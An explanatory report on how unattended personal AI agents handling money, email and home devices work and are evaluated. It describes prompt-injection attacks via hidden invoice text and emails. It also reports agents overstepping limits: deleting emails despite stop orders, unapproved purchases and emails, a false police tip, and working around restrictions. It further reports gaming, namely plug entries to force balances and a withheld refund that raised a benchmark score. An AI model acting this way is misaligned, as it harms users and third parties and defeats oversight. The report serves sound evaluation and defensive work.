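# Evaluating unattended personal AI agents that handle money, email and home devices

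## How a personal agent works and how it is tested

A personal agent is an AI system that acts through one person's accounts and devices, including when that person is not watching. A chatbot answers questions, but a personal agent can also read email, move an appointment, pay an invoice or turn down the thermostat without being asked each time. *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, an explainer from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, says that an agent becomes more useful as people connect more accounts, but the same access exposes their money and private information. An owner who reviewed every step would save little time, so most of an agent's work goes unread. Owners rely instead on tests that other people ran beforehand and on any alerts that follow.

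### The products

OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on machines they control, made this kind of agent popular. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) dates it to November 2025. Its following grew quickly in early 2026, and by May its page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, had more than 360,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks). Owners extend it with "skills", add-on packages that often come from strangers. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. OpenAI has since published an undated engineering post on how it runs persistent agents of this type in-house.

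By the end of September 2026, Meta's personal agent, Muse, had topped the free-app charts in the United States and Canada, and The Indian Express cited an estimate of 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later claimed more than 10 million users, according to a Fortune headline of 22 October that ran alongside Shao (2026), *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and an agent from the start-up Instinct were already competing with Muse when OpenAI introduced its "dots" on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, can reach more than 4,000 apps. Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, for professionals and small businesses. By then Google had an agent called Gemini Spark, and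 Instinct had raised $1 billion in its latest funding round, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

At the start of December 2026, dots had the widest documented reach. On 2 December, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was extending them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and opening them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Neither Muse nor Duet was available in Europe on 3 December, according to a news-agency report in Rhein-Zeitung, *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026). Duet launched as a research preview with a waiting list, only for US subscribers.

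### The cycle

Pirch and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model at the centre of the loop only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out what the model writes. The harness also supplies tools (small programs such as "send email" or "read calendar"), memory, instructions and a schedule.

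A cycle begins with a trigger, which may be a message from the user, a signal from another service that something has arrived, or a timer. The harness checks that the sender has permission to talk to the agent and then gathers context: the recent conversation, the user's preferences, relevant notes from memory and a description of each available tool. It sends all this to the model as a list of messages, with the new event at the end. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured line naming a tool and its settings, for example the calendar tool and next Thursday's date. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit. The agent then reports to the user, saves what it may need later, and waits. The saved information is its persistent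 state, and some of it is included as context in the next cycle.

Products differ mostly in what starts them and what they may do once running. According to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Duet looks through connected accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up the subscriber's usage allowance. When an OpenAI dot has no assigned task, it does background research with read-only tools, so it cannot send messages or change anything in an app.

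The user often sees only the end of the cycle. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, the channel and a verbosity setting determine how much of the intermediate work is shown. If the final message sounds positive, the user may miss a wrong figure in an earlier tool call.

### An ordinary day

A household might connect an agent to its email, calendar, budget spreadsheet and thermostat, and tell it to answer routine scheduling emails by itself. A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment, sending a message or unlocking a door.

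| Time and trigger | What the agent does | Consequential action? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00, timer | Finds an $84 electricity bill in the inbox and enters it in the budget spreadsheet | Yes: the family plans its spending from that sheet | Nobody, until someone opens the sheet |
| 7:01, same cycle | Saves a note that the bill falls due on the 28th | No: the note stays inside the agent | Nobody |
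| 11:20, new email | Checks the calendar and tells a plumber that Thursday at three suits | Yes: the plumber will turn up | The plumber, and the user only by looking in the sent folder |
| 16:30, timer | Sees that the family gets home at six and sets the heating to 20 °C | Yes: the boiler burns fuel | The family feels the warmth, but nobody reads the log |

Three of those actions had effects outside the agent, and the user watched none of them. If the agent had typed $48 instead of $84, the spreadsheet would look normal, and the user might first learn of the mistake from a letter from the electricity company.

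Real products show the user more of this. Anthropic designed Duet to check with its user before a step that would send a message, spend money, sign a document or delete something, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). The owner of a dot can open its cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, which helps only if the owner looks. But approvals do not cover everything that follows from them. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet* has a mock-up in which a café owner approves a $640 health-permit fee. The agent pays, then mentions that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. The mock-up shows an approval for the fee but none for the request. It is an advertisement, and the owner may have agreed to that step earlier. Still, most people would call a message to a government office consequential, and this one appears only in a report afterward.

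### Three causes of harm

Suppose an agent pays $84 from a family's bank account when it should not have. It may have made a mistake, such as misreading the bill and paying a company that the family had already paid. It may have exceeded its scope, the set of actions the user has authorised for a task, by paying the bill without error when the user had only asked for a record of it. Or an outsider may have manipulated it, as when a thief sends a bill containing an instruction to send the money elsewhere. A bank statement alone may not show which of these happened, but the record of what the agent read and did usually offers a better chance of finding out.

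Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* gives imagined, everyday examples of all three: a cheap flight that turns out to leave from a different airport, a $100 budget for a coffee maker that the agent treats as permission to buy one, and a phishing email disguised as a notice about an expiring subscription. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reported that Anthropic concedes its own product, Duet, can misjudge how urgent something is.

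OpenAI classifies the risks differently. On 29 October 2026, it introduced a new edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition names three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model itself, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The previous edition had separated misaligned goals from execution errors. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he would have kept that distinction and suggests four categories. The distinction is useful for personal agents because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. A misread digit calls for better reading or a check against the bank's figures, while an unauthorised payment calls for tighter permissions. A developer who labels both "model failure" still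 has to work out which one to fix. Harmful instructions from the user matter less here, since the user is usually the one who stands to lose.

Manipulation mostly takes the form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent may mistake for its user's. The weakness comes from the cycle, because the harness gives the model the user's request and the text of the bill in the same list of messages. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined mix trusted and untrusted material in this way. The model then has to work out which sentences are instructions it should follow. Developers add written warnings against following strangers' instructions, but those warnings are also text in the list, and later text can override them. Anyone who can get an email into the inbox can attempt this attack without a password.

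Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security firm Cloudsine, described to CNA how this works with an invoice. The attacker hides an instruction in white text, so a person sees an ordinary document while the agent reads a command to redirect the payment or skip the safety checks. When his team tried this in a simulated bank, the agent redirected the money, even though the team had not considered the system especially vulnerable. CNA does not report how many times the team tried the attack, so its success rate is unknown.

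### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation gives an agent a task under controlled conditions and scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms, which the electricity bill can illustrate.

The task is the assignment together with a definition of success. Here, the agent must record this month's bill without paying it. The environment is where the agent works, in this case a fake inbox, spreadsheet and bank. The agent's own harness gives the model its tools and memory, and a separate evaluation harness sets up the environment, starts the agent and records each step. One complete run is a rollout (Anthropic calls it a trial), which a grader then scores. For the bill, a few lines of code can check that the new row contains $84 and that the bank balance has not changed. Code is cheap and consistent but tends to fail good answers that its author did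 not foresee. To judge whether an email was tactful, testers often use a second model with a written rubric, and they calibrate that model against human graders, who are slower and cost more.

A careful grader checks the state of the environment rather than relying on the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, failed a flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic regards this as a flaw in the test, but the airline might disagree, as might anyone testing whether an agent stays within its limits.

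An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The story comes from a vendor's blog, but the lesson applies to any personal agent. A model that does well in a laboratory's harness may not do as well in an app that gives it different tools and memory.

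Models vary from run to run, so a single successful rollout is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds at least once in k runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, called pass@k, and every time with probability p^k, called pass^k. With p at 75% and three runs, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the best one, but an unattended agent that handles bills needs a high pass^k. At 99% per bill, the chance of getting through 100 bills without an error is about 37%. Real errors also cluster, because an agent that misreads a bill with a confusing layout will probably misread it again next month.

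A reported failure rate should include its denominator. If an agent has no failures in 100 rollouts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The report should also specify whether a 2% failure rate means 2% of rollouts, individual tool calls, or attempted attacks, since one rollout may contain dozens of tool calls.

### Before and after release

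Ordinary pre-release tests use situations the testers thought of, with outcomes they can check. In red-teaming, people or other models actively try to make the system fail. Heng's invoice is a small example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a large one, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out of the sealed systems where it trains new ones. That exercise tests containment during training, so it reveals little about whether a dot would fall for a fake invoice. Testing that requires giving a red team an inbox and a bank account to attack.

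Monitoring after release covers real use, including situations nobody thought to test. OpenAI says that it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and that it now monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, including every internal one that uses tools. But monitoring, unlike laboratory testing, has no answer key. If an agent records an $84 bill as $48 in a spreadsheet, the grader in a test can catch the error because it has the correct amount. In a real household, a monitor that reads the agent's log finds only a well-formed entry with a plausible number, so a person or another program has to check the bill to find the mistake.

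## Keeping records and moving money

An agent that only keeps records moves no money, but its mistakes can still go unnoticed. To catch a $48 entry for an $84 bill, someone has to compare the agent's record with one kept by somebody else, such as a bank statement, which bookkeepers call reconciliation. Chris Franco, a New York entrepreneur interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, lets agents search his Gmail inbox and organise his receipts into a spreadsheet so that he can cancel subscriptions he no longer wants. He said that within ten minutes he had a few he wasn't using. He could check each of those quickly, but a subscription the agent missed would not be in the spreadsheet, and he would have to search the inbox or the bank statement himself to find it.

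### From purchase to reconciled record

To log a transaction, the agent imports it, matches it with other records of the same event, categorizes it, writes the entry and later reconciles the whole record with the bank's.

Importing can go wrong even when the model reads everything correctly. If the connection to the bank drops after the harness has saved 25 of 40 new transactions, and the harness starts again from the beginning, those 25 end up in the spreadsheet twice. Programmers prevent this by using the bank's reference number for each transaction and skipping any transaction whose number is already in the spreadsheet. Without reference numbers, the agent has to guess which rows are duplicates, and it may delete the second of two real bus fares because both cost $3 on the same day.

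Meta's Muse made that kind of mistake with a guest list, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Two children invited to a 13th-birthday party had the same first name. Muse merged them into one guest, so the list showed only one of them coming. The mother, Shalini Dinesh, double-checked the list and corrected it.

In matching, by contrast, the agent has to recognise that two records belong together. When a family moves $500 from its checking account to savings, the bank lists $500 going out and $500 coming in. An agent that fails to pair them will report $500 of spending and $500 of income that never happened. A similar error occurs with credit cards if the agent logs each purchase and then logs the monthly bill payment as another expense, which counts the same spending twice.

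Wrong categories are harder to notice because they don't change the overall total. If the agent files a prescription under groceries, the family may find out only when someone adds up the year's medical costs for a tax return. The mistake can also recur. If the agent saves a note that a warehouse store sells groceries, it will file tyres bought there next month under groceries too.

An agent that keeps financial records can invent plausible entries. Given a blurred photo of a receipt, for example, it may fill in a likely shop and price. To catch invented entries, every entry must carry the bank's reference number, and a few lines of code reject any entry whose number the bank does not have. Cash purchases have no such number, so someone has to keep the receipt.

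When an account is reconciled, the opening balance plus money in, minus money out, should equal the closing balance. Suppose the family starts June with $2,000, receives $3,000 and spends $2,600. The bank's closing balance is $2,400, but the spreadsheet's is $2,436 because the $84 electricity bill was entered as $48. A bookkeeper who sees the $36 difference will suspect swapped digits, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. She looks for a bill that fits and corrects the entry.

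An agent told to "make the books balance" may take a shortcut and add a row labelled "miscellaneous adjustment, $36", which accountants call a plug. The totals then match, but the electricity figure is still wrong, the records contain a second false entry, and the $36 difference that could have led someone to the mistake is gone. It is safer to tell the agent to list every difference and change nothing until it has found the cause.

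Comparing closing balances is a good first check, but several of these failures get past it:

| Failure | Effect on the closing balance | A check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase imported twice | Too low by the price | Look for repeated reference numbers |
| Transfer not paired | None, if both accounts are in the record | Search for equal and opposite amounts a few days apart |
| Wrong category | None | Compare a sample of rows with the receipts |
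| Invented expense | Too low by the invented amount | Look up the reference number at the bank |
| Forced adjustment | Hides whatever difference was there | Reject any row with no transaction behind it |

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent makes 200 entries a month, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of a month without errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and the chance of a year without errors is roughly one in 30 billion. The agent averages two errors a month, so a family that never reconciles its accounts will have about 24 wrong entries after a year.

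For nine months out of ten to be free of errors at this volume, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.05%, or one wrong entry in 1,900. An accuracy of 99% would look good in test results but falls well short of this.

Monthly reconciliation would remove only some of the 24 errors. If half are wrong categories, even a perfect comparison with the bank's balances leaves those 12. Reconciling monthly does make the other 12 much easier to find. Someone looking for a $36 difference at the end of June has 200 rows to search. By December there may be 2,400, and the $36 is combined with other errors, some in the opposite direction. Two errors can even cancel out, so that the balance is correct although the records are wrong.

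Real errors cluster, though, and an agent's saved notes can make the clusters large. One bad note about a shop that the family visits every week produces 52 wrong entries a year. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more months without errors but puts more errors in the months that have them. Clustered errors are easier to repair, because correcting the note and re-running the year fixes all 52, but someone who checks ten random rows could easily miss them all. A count of errors also doesn't measure their size, and one mistake about the rent matters more than 24 about coffee.

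### Tests with simulated businesses

AccountingBench, which the accounting start-up Penrose published in 2025, measured this build-up of errors with a real company's books. The models had to close the accounts each month for a year, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. Each month started from the books the model had left the month before, so mistakes carried over. The best models of the time stayed within about 5% of the accountant's figures in the early months, but were off by more than 15% by the end of the year. Penrose also found that some models, when their balance did not match the bank's, pulled in unrelated transactions until it did.

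If the model's context shows that it will pass once two totals agree, it can pass without finding the error. A grader therefore needs an answer key for individual entries, or at least for each account, as Penrose had.

Vending-Bench, from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, tests how well a model runs a business rather than how well it keeps records. In the original version of February 2025, a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine in simulated time, so months pass in hours. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing. It treated the business as closed and the continuing $2 fee as theft, and wrote to the FBI. The model's account of its situation was wrong, and checking it against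 the terms it had received at the start would have shown that the fee was correct.

The second version runs for a simulated year and ranks models by the money they have at the end. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead with about $8,000. Andon Labs reviewed the model's actions and found that it had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which raised its score. A household would not want an agent that withholds money it owes, even if that left the household with a higher balance.

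These results come from models that their developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how well a current agent would do. Neither test covers household finances. AccountingBench comes closer, but a company has an accountant, invoices and a fixed monthly routine. A household may instead have two people with separate cards, a shared account, a friend who repays half of a dinner, and missing receipts. It also has no professionally kept books to check the agent's work against.

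A tester could build a bookkeeping test around an invented household. The test would generate a year of transactions with known categories, including refunds, transfers and automatic payments, and cut the connection during some imports. The grader would count the wrong rows, add up the dollars involved, and separately count adjustments that had no transaction behind them. The grader would also check whether the agent reported differences it could not explain, since an agent that leaves a $36 difference open and reports it is more useful than one that makes up an adjustment to get the totals to match.

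### Payments

A family can correct a spreadsheet by typing over it, but to get a payment back, it needs the recipient, and perhaps a bank, to cooperate.

When an agent pays the wrong account, it has often matched the payee's name to the wrong details. The family may have two plumbers called Dave in its contacts, or the agent may have saved an account number that the electricity company no longer uses. A thief can also supply the wrong details, as in the invoice test that Heng Chuansong's team ran in a simulated bank. Checking the payee against a list of accounts the user has approved guards against all of these except the outdated number, which would be on the list.

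Agents get amounts wrong when they misplace decimal points, misread currencies or ignore budgets. Users often try to enforce a budget with an instruction such as "Don't spend more than $25". Lynette Owens, who works in consumer education at TrendLife, told CBS News that criminals can use prompt injection to make an agent ignore such a limit. A prepaid card with $25 on it caps spending regardless of what the model has read. Robinhood, a US brokerage, applies the same idea to the accounts it offers for agents. These accounts keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a switch that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

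Repeated payments have much the same cause as repeated entries. Suppose the agent pays $84 and the bank carries out the payment, but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that retries will pay twice, while one that assumes success whenever a confirmation is missing may leave a bill unpaid because the payment really did fail. The agent should check the account first, or retry with the same identifier so that the bank can recognise the repeated request. An agent can also duplicate a payment it didn't make, for example by paying an electricity bill it finds in the inbox when the company already collects the money automatically.

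The best documented of these failures is an unapproved purchase, though the evidence is one customer's account. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had used Instinct's agent for about a month when she returned a swimsuit and asked it to suggest replacements sold by the same shop. It picked one and messaged her an approval link. Benning says she gave no approval, yet an email arrived confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she could not cancel the order.

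Her explanation, in the story carried by Mint, was that Instinct sends an approval link for anything bought with a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. The article has no response from Instinct, so the cause remains her inference, though a plausible one. A developer who thinks of approval as a step in paying by card will put the check in the card-payment tool, which the agent doesn't use when it spends store credit. The check should apply to every purchase, however it is paid for. This agent would get a perfect score on a test suite that contained only card purchases, so testers also need cases with store credit, gift cards, loyalty points, cards already on file with a shop and free trials that turn into subscriptions.

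Benning also complained about a restaurant booking. While she was in New York, the agent reserved a dinner for her on a night when it knew she had other plans. No money moved at the time, but the restaurant had a no-show fee of $50 a head. The agent cancelled at her request, and the restaurant agreed to waive the fee. A rule that requires approval only when money leaves an account would allow such a booking. The agent would need to ask before taking on an obligation, and obligations are harder to detect than payments because the fee may be in the small print of a booking page.

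She also said that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time, but this is her impression and not a measured rate. It also doesn't distinguish a clumsy restaurant suggestion from an unwanted purchase. An evaluation of payments needs a separate figure for unwanted purchases.

### The bank restrictions of October 2026

Two US financial firms blocked outside agents without waiting for test results. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said on an earnings call that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customer accounts. Two days later, Charles Schwab chief executive Rick Wurster said that his brokerage was blocking them too. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports both statements, citing CNBC for Dimon's. A JPMorgan spokeswoman confirmed to CNBC that the bank was blocking external agents from acting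 for retail customers.

On 22 October, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that major banks were detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts. The report says that some of these agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centres. It attributes all this to unnamed sources.

Reuters published its own report the same day, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, by Nair, Basil and colleagues. It cites two people who confirmed that major banks were blocking agents from operating in accounts and making transactions. Reuters relied on Axios for the claim that agents had acted independently, so that claim has only one set of sources. The blocking has two, plus public statements from several firms.

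Another reason for caution about that claim is that the bank cannot see what the customer asked the agent to do. In most of these cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password, so the bank sees only a login and a series of clicks. Mills herself reports that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is user-directed, and one executive said their bank struggled even to tell one agent from another. An agent that calls a help line may have gone beyond its instructions, or its user may have told it to "sort this out with the bank".

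The word "unauthorised" causes some confusion here. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent that uses a customer's password breaks the bank's rules even when the customer has agreed to everything it does. A person in the industry told Nair and colleagues that a transaction cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Customers have more reason to care whether the agent stayed within its scope, which a count of blocked logins does not measure.

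The banks' on-the-record statements were narrower than the headlines. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents, according to sources, but its spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". A Chase spokesperson said customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Citigroup said it does not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or transact through its digital platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Axios also named Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but did not quote it.

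None of these reports established that a customer had lost money. Gulf News says so outright, and IBTimes UK notes that Axios neither counted the affected accounts nor identified any confirmed losses. This is only mildly reassuring, because a bank that cannot distinguish an agent from its owner would record an agent's mistaken payment as the owner's, and the owner might blame a typing error. Losses caused by agents could therefore go unrecognized for some time.

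Schwab is the only firm that gave numbers. In mid-October, Wurster put blocked attempts by major agents at ten to twenty a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. On 28 October, he told a conference that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" a week. Both figures were loose spoken estimates, and they may not count the same thing. They also leave out any agent that Schwab failed to recognise.

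Even 50 attempts a week is very few for a firm that holds more than $13 trillion of client assets. Wurster took the low count as a sign that clients have little interest in handing over their logins. He may be right, but customers who know that Schwab blocks agents have little reason to try. Schwab also has a commercial interest in blocking them. It introduced its own assistant, Charley, in late September, and Cohen reports that its shares had earlier fallen by more than 6% in a single session on fears about Muse. Still, a brokerage with no product to protect would also have good security reasons to refuse shared passwords.

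### Read-only access

Most banks have approved read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, according to Mills. The customer approves a connection through the bank or a provider the bank accepts. The connection lets the agent fetch balances and transactions but has no command for sending money, and the agent never holds the customer's password. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have worked this way for years. Citigroup permits limited access through approved providers, and JPMorgan lets outside tools view account data but not send money or pay bills, according to Digital Trends.

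EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial in which traders can connect one AI model, while Schwab controls the login and bars the model from moving client funds. Schwab is building the connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. What an agent can do depends on which tools the firm offers through MCP, so the protocol does not by itself make a connection read-only.

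"Cannot move money" is a looser restriction than "read-only" because it can still allow trades, which can lose money without moving any out of the account. Reports on Schwab do not always distinguish the two. IBTimes UK describes the planned connections as unable to initiate transactions, but Wurster said on the October earnings call that some clients were already trading through language models and that this was growing. Robinhood allows much more. According to Cohen, its customers have been able since May 2026 to connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit-card purchases without approval for each transaction.

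Read-only bank access is close to ideal for a household that wants its records kept. The agent gets each transaction from the bank instead of piecing it together from emailed receipts, which prevents many misread amounts. The bank's figures also give the family a reliable record to check the agent's spreadsheet against, provided that a separate program does the comparison. If the agent both fetches the figures and compares them, the family still has to trust the agent's own report that they match.

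The restriction protects only the account it applies to. Benning's bikini would still have arrived, because the shop held the store credit. An agent with a saved card can still make purchases, and one with access to the inbox can still answer a request for payment details.

Read-only access does not keep the information private either. Shane Mac, a start-up chief executive in Nashville, had given a Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts. He ran a second agent for his work account on Slack, the office messaging service. According to Mint, one of his employees then alerted him to a message in the team's Slack showing his checking and savings balances, the construction costs of a house project, and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. Mac said the agent had confused chat groups with similar names after an ambiguous instruction, and that the Grok Bot team told him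 it had fixed the problem. The bank connection had worked as designed, and no money had moved.

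## Reading email and writing to other people

When an agent can read an inbox, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. The agent can also read the messages other companies send to verify logins. Sending email raises a further problem, because the recipients had no part in setting up the agent.

### What an inbox exposes

An agent that browses the web sees an attacker's text only if it opens the wrong page, whereas email arrives without the agent doing anything. In many products a new message also triggers the agent, so a stranger can start it working as well as choose what it reads. OpenAI's *Prompt injections*, a guide for users, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to respond to the overnight emails. One of those emails misleads the agent into finding bank statements in the inbox and sending them to the attacker. The broad request is part of the problem.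 If the user had asked only for a reply to one named colleague, a search for bank statements would have been plainly outside the task.

These emails can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces one from 2025 that mixes office to-do items with a claim that the assistant already has permission to pass on an employee's details. Other attacks exploit the agent's ability to send email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI's automated attacker found a way to make an agent email a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, who would have had little reason to doubt it because it would have come from the user's own address.

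The other exposure comes from companies using email to identify their customers. When someone asks a shop to reset their password, the shop emails a link, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. Many services also email a short code to confirm a login. Both methods rely on only the account holder reading the inbox. An agent with access to the inbox and a browser can request a code, read it and enter an account that its owner never connected to it.

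Read-only access protects email less well than it protects a bank account, because anyone who sees a login code can use it. Owners can keep codes out of the inbox by switching important accounts to an authenticator app or a physical security key. Developers can have the harness withhold messages that contain codes or reset links, though such a filter will miss some unusual wordings.

Disconnecting an inbox may not end the exposure of its emails. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, reported that Instinct's agent summarised her emails three hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* attributes this to copies that Instinct had kept for searching. The last stored email reportedly dated from before the disconnection, so the episode doesn't show that the agent could still access her Gmail. Stored copies can remain sensitive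 if they contain documents such as tax returns, although any login codes in them expire within minutes.

### Why a sent message is hard to undo

The "undo" button in a mail program holds a message back for a few seconds. Once the message has gone, the recipient has a copy, and deleting it from the sender's sent folder doesn't remove that copy. The sender can only send a correction, which may come too late. For example, a plumber who reads that Thursday at three suits the family may turn down another job for that time before the correction arrives.

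The plumber also never agreed to deal with an agent, and may not know that software wrote the message. The user chose the product, connected the accounts and set the permissions, but the plumber has no settings to change. He will reasonably hold the family to any promise in the message.

People who receive an agent's messages also give it information. When Shalini Dinesh let Meta's Muse organise her son's birthday party, it texted a release form to each parent and looked for restaurants that could deliver food suitable for guests with allergies, according to Mint. This was useful, and Mint reports no complaint from the parents, but details about other people's children passed through an agent that only Dinesh had chosen.

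### Four incidents

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an overfull inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. It began deleting the emails instead. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. This account, from PoweredByAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), is based on Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of the stop messages.

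The cause is less certain. Yue had first tried the same setup on a small "toy" inbox, where it behaved well. Blogshop's *Rookie Mistake* reports that she suspected the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary to make room. If the summary left out the instruction to make suggestions only, the model would have kept working without it. That could explain the deletions, but not why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. This could happen if the harness held new messages until the current job ended, so there may have been two faults. A test with a few dozen emails would probably have missed the problem, so testers should include inboxes as large as people's real ones.

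Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported a smaller failure, in which Instinct's agent sent an email from her account without checking with her. She called the email innocuous but disconnected her email because the agent had broken her trust. The company that operates Instinct later said it had made changes to prevent some actions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. The company's reply is consistent with her account but doesn't confirm the details. A test that scored only damage would have missed this failure, even though it was serious enough to lose a user's trust.

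Anthropic has also seen unrequested emails in its own testing. The company said in a February 2026 report on sabotage risks that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without human permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

Shane Mac's agent sent accurate information to the wrong people when it posted his bank balances to his company's Slack. The employee who alerted him attached a screenshot documenting the disclosure, but Mac's explanation of the cause relies on his memory. When he asked the agent what had happened, it replied, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period." An apology like this is weak evidence about the cause because the model writes it afterwards, in answer to a question. A log of the tool calls would show which chat the agent had selected and what it had read beforehand.

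The false police tip has the best evidence of the four, since both the company and the recipient confirmed it. It came from a test agent at Anthropic, not anyone's personal agent. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby, and submitted the form. According to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, the page did not describe a suspect.

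The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials did not explain why it went to spam, so the city may have been lucky. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic said this and the other incidents it disclosed had minimal real-world impact. That seems right about the outcome, but Anthropic had no control over the spam filter that produced it.

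Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A law professor argues in PhillyVoice that the model treated anything not on this list as acceptable, while a human worker would have known not to send the police an invented eyewitness account. Adding "do not submit forms" would have prevented this incident, but it would also stop an agent from booking a dentist's appointment. The missing rule was closer to "do not tell people untrue things", which applies to every channel.

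Anthropic disclosed a second case that looks similar but needs a different fix. A model was practising on a copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the real site. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The company says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It ended the automated test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports.

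### Leaks without an attacker

Mac's balances reached his colleagues although nobody was trying to steal them. Most research on leaks has focused on deliberate theft, so the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly studied ordinary use. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as scheduling meetings, handling refunds and booking flights.

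The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the main scoring criteria but built their test environments separately, to see whether the findings depended on one team's setup. Most tools ran on local copies of real services, and the teams left irrelevant files and records in place, so each agent had to choose what to open. A second model played the user and gave short answers, as busy people do. Every task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria covering correctness (whether the agent did the job) and safety (whether it handled the data properly). To check whether a password had gone out in an email, the grading model read the actual command that sent the email.

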